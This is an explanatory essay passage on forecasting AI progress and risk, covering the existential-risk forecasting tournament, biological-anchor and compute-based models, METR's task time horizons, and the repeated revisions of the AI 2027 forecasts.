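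One commenter on the post suggested that worried people rely on long arguments because they are predicting a break with precedent, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another accepted this but didn't consider it an excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade a group of clever people with excellent forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds. That is a fair point against great confidence in doom, but much weaker support for the sceptics' 0.12%, because their records come mostly from questions on which slow change was a good assumption.

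### Who was in the room

Some commentators think the experts' risk estimates were high because of who signed up. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have worried about AI for years, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Joining a months-long debate about existential risk is also a much more unusual choice for an academic than for a hobbyist forecaster, so the experts who agreed may be unusually open to strange ideas. And people who already think a risk is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it.

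Selection could also have worked in the opposite direction. Karger suggests that the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the risks were negligible and would rather do crosswords. The superforecasters who joined may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

Others blame the superforecasters' ignorance of AI. One participant reported that a teammate thought humanity could go extinct only if God decided to end the world, and that only about a third of the team took part in discussion. Another complained instead that most of the worried participants had only a surface understanding of machine learning. These are anecdotes, but they make it hard to treat either median as the considered judgment of people who had mastered the subject.

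Skilled forecasters outside the tournament didn't all share the superforecasters' view. Samotsvety, a small team with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by the same date. The questions differ, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but the wording can hardly explain a twelvefold difference. The forecasting website Metaculus was in between, with about 4% for an AI catastrophe and 1.9% for extinction. Samotsvety's estimate comes from only 13 people, who may have influenced each other, but it shows that forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates.

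### What the resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned AI performance, which both groups had badly underestimated. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
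| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were clearly less wrong on AI. But across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because experts made worse mistakes on other subjects. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate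 on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

After months of research and debate, neither group's individual forecasters beat trend extrapolation or a rule that predicts no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

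Short-range accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about long-range risk. Karger had expected this a year earlier, because participants who disagreed sharply about extinction had made similar forecasts for the next few years. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

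The tournament's participants underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, even though they had months to learn that other forecasters had just badly underestimated both. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest with prizes for forecasting benchmark scores. Its forecasters expected the best MATH score to be about 13% in June 2022, and it was 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering. These results came out while the tournament was running.

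A later group did better. At the turn of 2025, the respondents whose forecasts Epoch AI reviewed predicted the best scores at the end of that year:

| Test | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
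| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The first two forecasts were nearly exact, but the one for SWE-Bench was too optimistic. These forecasters had some advantages over the tournament's participants. They forecast one year ahead instead of two or three, and OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% during the survey, so later respondents had much less of the increase left to predict. But they were also willing to predict very large jumps, which the tournament's superforecasters mostly were not.

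### How the dates have moved

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI roughly 50 years away. By the start of 2025, the median was 2031. The site's test for AGI includes some oddly demanding requirements, such as assembling a model car, but it didn't change over those years. Either the forecasters learned an enormous amount in less than five years, or their 2020 forecast deserved little trust to begin with.

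In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In the spring 2026 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The definitions and many of the participants differ, so the change in each group's date means little, but superforecasters no longer give later dates than experts.

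This ought to affect the extinction estimates. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Anyone who accepts that figure and thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2047 should put the risk at 0.5% or more, which is above the widely cited estimate of 0.38%. This calculation is rough because the panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and is therefore easier to meet.

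The panel's forecasts for mathematics and coding tests have also been too low, which was the tournament's main fault. In November 2026 the writer Scott Alexander wrote that AI forecasting systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions but also underestimate AI. This is some evidence against the theory that superforecasters missed AI progress because they knew too little about it. Expecting little change works well on most forecasting questions, so people and AI systems that become good forecasters by practising on those questions will probably learn to rely on it.

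## Forecasts calculated from computing power and measured trends

Compute-based models make the opposite assumption, that fast growth will continue. This has some support from the tournament, where individual forecasters could not beat trend extrapolation. Most arguments about these models are about the threshold for transformative AI, measured in computing power or test scores.

### Biological anchors

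The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

Nobody knows how much computation that is, so she compared it with several biological quantities and weighted each comparison. She assumed a brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second.

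| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours to weeks | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
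| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation all animal brains have done since neurons first evolved | 10% |

She left the last 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough. The anchors are very far apart, from 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime (a billion seconds of childhood and youth at 10¹⁵ operations a second) to about 10⁴¹ for evolution. Training GPT-3 had already used roughly a third of the lifetime figure, and the model hadn't transformed much, so the low weight on that anchor is easy to understand.

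Cotra then projected the largest training run that anyone could afford each year. She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of American GDP. She also expected computation per dollar to double every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation required every two or three years. The weighted anchors give the probability that the largest affordable run in a given year is large enough, and that probability passes 50% in about 2050.

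The calculation is easier to follow with one requirement instead of six. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that transformative AI needs 1,000 times as much computation as today's largest training run:

years = log(gap) / log(growth per year)

If computation grows fourfold a year, the 1,000-fold gap closes in log(1,000) / log(4), or about 5.0 years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the gap closes in about 2.8 years. If the requirement is another 1,000 times larger, both figures double.

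In *Two-Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had adopted a more specific and somewhat lower bar for transformative AI, and she now thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough. She also gave more weight to the possibility that progress would attract investment and speed up research.

### Whether brains are relevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected this approach entirely in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that engineers don't build AI the way evolution built brains, so the amount of computation that evolution or a brain used has little bearing on how much an AI will need. One good idea can change the requirement enormously, and hardware trends can't predict when that idea will come. He also noted that Cotra's median forecast was 30 years away, about as far off as people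 have always predicted human-level AI to be.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that he used the report to set loose bounds, not to find a date. He thus mostly accepted that the anchors cannot pick out a year. He argued that if people will be able to afford a brute-force imitation of a brain this century, the chance of transformative AI this century can't be tiny, and better ideas would only bring it forward. This argument supports "probably this century" fairly well, but it gives little support to a forecast of 2050.

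The method's record is better than one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls it surprisingly good, citing Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Shane Legg, who has given even odds for 2028 since 2001. Those dates looked eccentric at the time but no longer do, though neither has arrived yet. Hans Moravec was wrong in his first forecast, made in 1988, which gave 2010 as the date for human-level AI on supercomputers.

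Later measurements showed that Cotra's weakest input was the assumed pace of progress in algorithms and computation, not the biological estimates. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance had been halving about every eight months, whereas Cotra had assumed every two or three years. Epoch AI also found that the computation used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, while Cotra's assumptions about spending and prices imply growth of about 1.9-fold a year from 2025.

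Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. Effective compute would take 43 years to grow from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor at the roughly 2.5-fold yearly rate her assumptions imply. At twelvefold yearly growth it would take 16 years, though spending would almost certainly hit a limit first.

### Replacing or extending the anchors

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to estimate the computation needed to automate a job without using the brain as a reference. They started from scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that relate a language model's prediction error to the computation used to train it. Some of the error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest measures how far the model's writing differs from human writing, and so determines how much text an ideal judge must read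 to tell them apart. If this avoidable error is 0.01 units (nats) per word fragment, the judge needs about ln(10) / 0.01 = 230 fragments to reach odds of ten to one. They took the requirement for automating a job to be the training computation at which the judge could no longer tell the difference over a text as long as the job needs.

Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as a rough upper bound, since an AI might do the work without imitating people so exactly. Their calculation assumes that scaling laws hold far beyond the training runs used to fit them, and that writing indistinguishable from an expert's is as useful as the expert. The second assumption is doubtful for any work that involves discovering something new.

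Epoch AI's GATE keeps an anchor-style training requirement but adds feedback. As AI automates more tasks, it makes further investment and research more productive, which brings full automation closer. With its median settings, GATE gives 2034 for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project. Tom Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model works in a similar way and gave 2040. When updated for the growth in computing and algorithms since then, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Both models also describe what follows full automation, but their developers don't claim they do this well.

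### METR's time horizon

By 2025 modellers had another way to set the requirement. Researchers at METR proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs to do them (Kwa et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs each AI on every task about six times and fits a curve to the results, as explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write the curve is

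P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.8, and so roughly a one-in-four chance on an eight-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI works. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the AI's chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire, not by somebody who knows the project.

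Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. When METR rebuilt its task suite in January 2026, the long-run doubling time remained 196 days, but the recent trend was much steeper. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) so quickly.

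That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, still a tenfold increase per year. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) in response.

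The Opus figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks left that the model could fail. METR warned on its page that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but its full title also includes a warning that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. That is a serious problem for anyone extrapolating the trend. Every doubling makes human comparison times more expensive to collect.

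### What a longer horizon means

Two statistical checks suggest that the trend is more robust than the individual time horizon estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's longer tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

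The other check is more of a problem for extrapolation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time in the past may partly reflect the range of task lengths AI was progressing through.

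Task choice is the larger objection. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer, and it reports similar exponential growth there from very different starting levels. It has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

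In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

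The difference in level isn't surprising, since METR has always warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. The difference in growth matters more, because a constant gap would delay a forecast by a fixed number of doublings, while a widening gap could delay it indefinitely. But Naam's evidence for a widening gap covers about four months at one company, and the METR horizons used in the comparison are estimates converted from scores on a general index of AI ability. People may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down an internal success rate even if the models were getting much better.

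### AI 2027 and the shape of the curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It gives 2027 as the most likely single year, but its medians are somewhat later.

One of the timelines models behind the scenario extended METR's trend until it reached a horizon that the modellers judged long enough for a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that could do the work of a company full of its best programmers, but much faster. The model also accounted for AI speeding up AI research. The modellers considered both ordinary exponential growth, where every doubling takes equally long, and a "superexponential" curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They included the steeper curve because they thought AI should eventually beat people at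 tasks of any length, which means an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches one.

The blogger titotal attacked this in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025), arguing that the assumed curve produced the early date almost regardless of the data. The arithmetic supports this. If the first doubling takes T months, infinitely many doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

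so with T at five months the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, wherever it started. The effect on a finite target, here a horizon of 2,000 hours or about a working year, is nearly as strong:

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1 second | 114 months | 45 months |

Starting with an AI 3,600 times worse delays the predicted date by almost five years on the exponential curve but by only 11 months on the superexponential. The modellers accepted several of titotal's corrections but kept the superexponential as their preferred curve. That choice strongly affects their forecasts. With median settings, the original model gave January 2027 with the superexponential and September 2028 with the exponential. In the later model, Kokotajlo's date moved by five years when he switched curves.

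Early evidence went against the steep version. When METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the superexponential line on the AI 2027 graph reached four hours by the end of that year.

### Four revisions in nineteen months

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, has since changed its forecasts repeatedly. In this table, an "automated coder" is an AI that a company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and all its human programmers.

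| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028 (model) |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2031 (model) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all authors) |

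The December 2025 delay of three to five years came mostly from fixing the model, and very little of it from new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years to a smaller boost from early automation. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it overestimated, partly because of a bug, how much the AIs built between now and the superhuman coder would speed up research. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computation that experiments use. Changed settings added another year, of which 0.6 years reflected 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected.

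New measurements played a larger part in the April revisions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new models had stayed on the faster trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change was a judgement about the capability required, which METR's data could not have supplied.

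In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published by August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) regarded this as a huge weakness of the method, since it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and guessed that an automated coder needs an uplift of 20. That part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. The endpoint is clearer under this method, but current uplift is much harder to measure. The evidence ranged from a METR study's 1.04–1.2 to an average of 4 in a survey of Anthropic's employees.

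The same update estimates that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 depicted. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put the pace at about 65%. That is a good result for a scenario many people dismissed as science fiction, although its authors did the grading, and the August figure left out some older predictions included in February. The scenario also wrongly had China merging its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026. Some of the scenario's accuracy may come from Kokotajlo's judgement rather than any model, since he describes his well-regarded 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as almost entirely intuition.

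The November change followed a single report. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR measured 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, or 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

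Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. In response, they made several simple extrapolations. Most put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027, and one put it in mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their model that matched the 1.7 speedup, which gave a median of February 2027.

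The February date deserves the least weight. The model gave the actual result less than a 4% chance, which is evidence that something in the model is wrong, and keeping only the runs that matched the result assumes that the rest of the model is right. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations avoid this problem, but several of them rely on Anthropic's data or its employees' reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

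Outsiders can't check the main evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration were 1.3, AI's part would be about 1.24 instead of 1.7, and much of the reason for moving the forecast to 2027 would disappear.
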